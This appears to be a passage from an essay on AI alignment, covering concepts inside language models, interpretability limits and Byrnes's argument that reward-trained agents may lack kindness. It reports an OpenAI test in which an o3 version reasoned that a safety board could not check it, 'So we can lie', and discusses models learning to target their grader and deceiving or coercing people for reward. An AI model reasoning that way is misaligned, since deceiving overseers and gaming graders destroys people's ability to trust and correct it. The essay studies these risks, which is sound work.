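Large language models contain recognisable human concepts too. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of the company's models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in pictures. When they amplified the pattern, the model produced text about the bridge in unrelated conversations, including claims to be the bridge.

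In a sense, this is what bmk described, where scanning a learned model for a concept simply works. But the model became preoccupied with the bridge, which is different from having the goal of keeping it standing. To build an AI that makes diamonds, a designer would also have to connect the concept of a diamond to the model's choices in the right way.

The concepts that researchers find also depend on their tools. Templeton and colleagues used a second network that breaks the model's activity into a long list of simpler patterns. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained two such networks on the same language model and data, but from different random starting points, only about 30% of the patterns matched in one large test. The well-known concepts may well be among the stable ones, but a list that changes so much can't be a complete inventory of everything in the model's picture of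 the world.

Meanings can also drift during training. OpenAI found that as o3's training went on, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in its reasoning increasingly referred to whatever was judging it from outside the task. Noticing this took a lot of manual reading, even though the reasoning was close to ordinary English.

Genewein and colleagues take from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence a reason to expect future AI systems to share fewer of our concepts. Lawrence argues that because people can say far less than they think, they have to form deep, compact concepts of the world and one another. Machines can exchange huge amounts of data, so they may not need such concepts, or may form very different ones. Training on human writing seems to pass on human concepts anyway, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether that will be enough.

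A language model's situation is somewhere between AIXI's and a child's. A child's idea of dogs and love of dogs can grow together, but a language model has most of its concepts before the first reward arrives. As in the diamond problem, there is a nearly finished world model to search. Nobody has to find the right concept in it by hand, because training strengthens whatever was active when the reward came. But the designers may not know which concept training strengthened, and it could be the concept of a grader, which the model also has.

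### Why kindness might not follow

In essays from 2025 and 2026, Byrnes argues that even if reward training forms values roughly as a human lifetime does, the values won't be roughly human, because the rewards are different. He thinks some of the brain's innate reward circuits are specifically social. One makes another person's happiness or suffering rewarding or painful to think about. Another rewards people for believing that someone they admire would approve of them, even when nobody is watching, which would help to explain why people can feel embarrassed about a text message they sent while alone.

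An AI has no such circuits unless somebody designs them. In 2025, Byrnes applied this point to a proposal by the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. A capable agent trained this way might learn to cooperate because cooperation usually brings reward, but Byrnes expects it to deceive or coerce people when that brings more. It makes little difference to this argument whether the agent wants the reward itself or the things that came with it, since neither has to include anyone's welfare.

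Byrnes treats today's language models as a partial exception. They learn much of their behaviour by predicting what people write, so they pick up kindness, along with everything else, by imitation. He thinks people work differently, and that watching someone do something doesn't by itself give a child the urge to do it.

The argument therefore depends on whether imitated motives survive as developers add more reward training, and the results are mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which values learned from documents persisted through later harmlessness training, and another in which a small amount of conflicting data erased them. Their own models kept some of what the constitution taught and lost much of the rest. In one test OpenAI describes, o3 reasoned that a safety board couldn't check its private answers, "So we can lie", and then considered that a hidden evaluation might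 catch it. Its reasoning includes the risk of getting caught but nothing like shame. This version of o3 had no safety training, so the test shows how a model can reason after being rewarded for solving problems, not how the finished product behaves.
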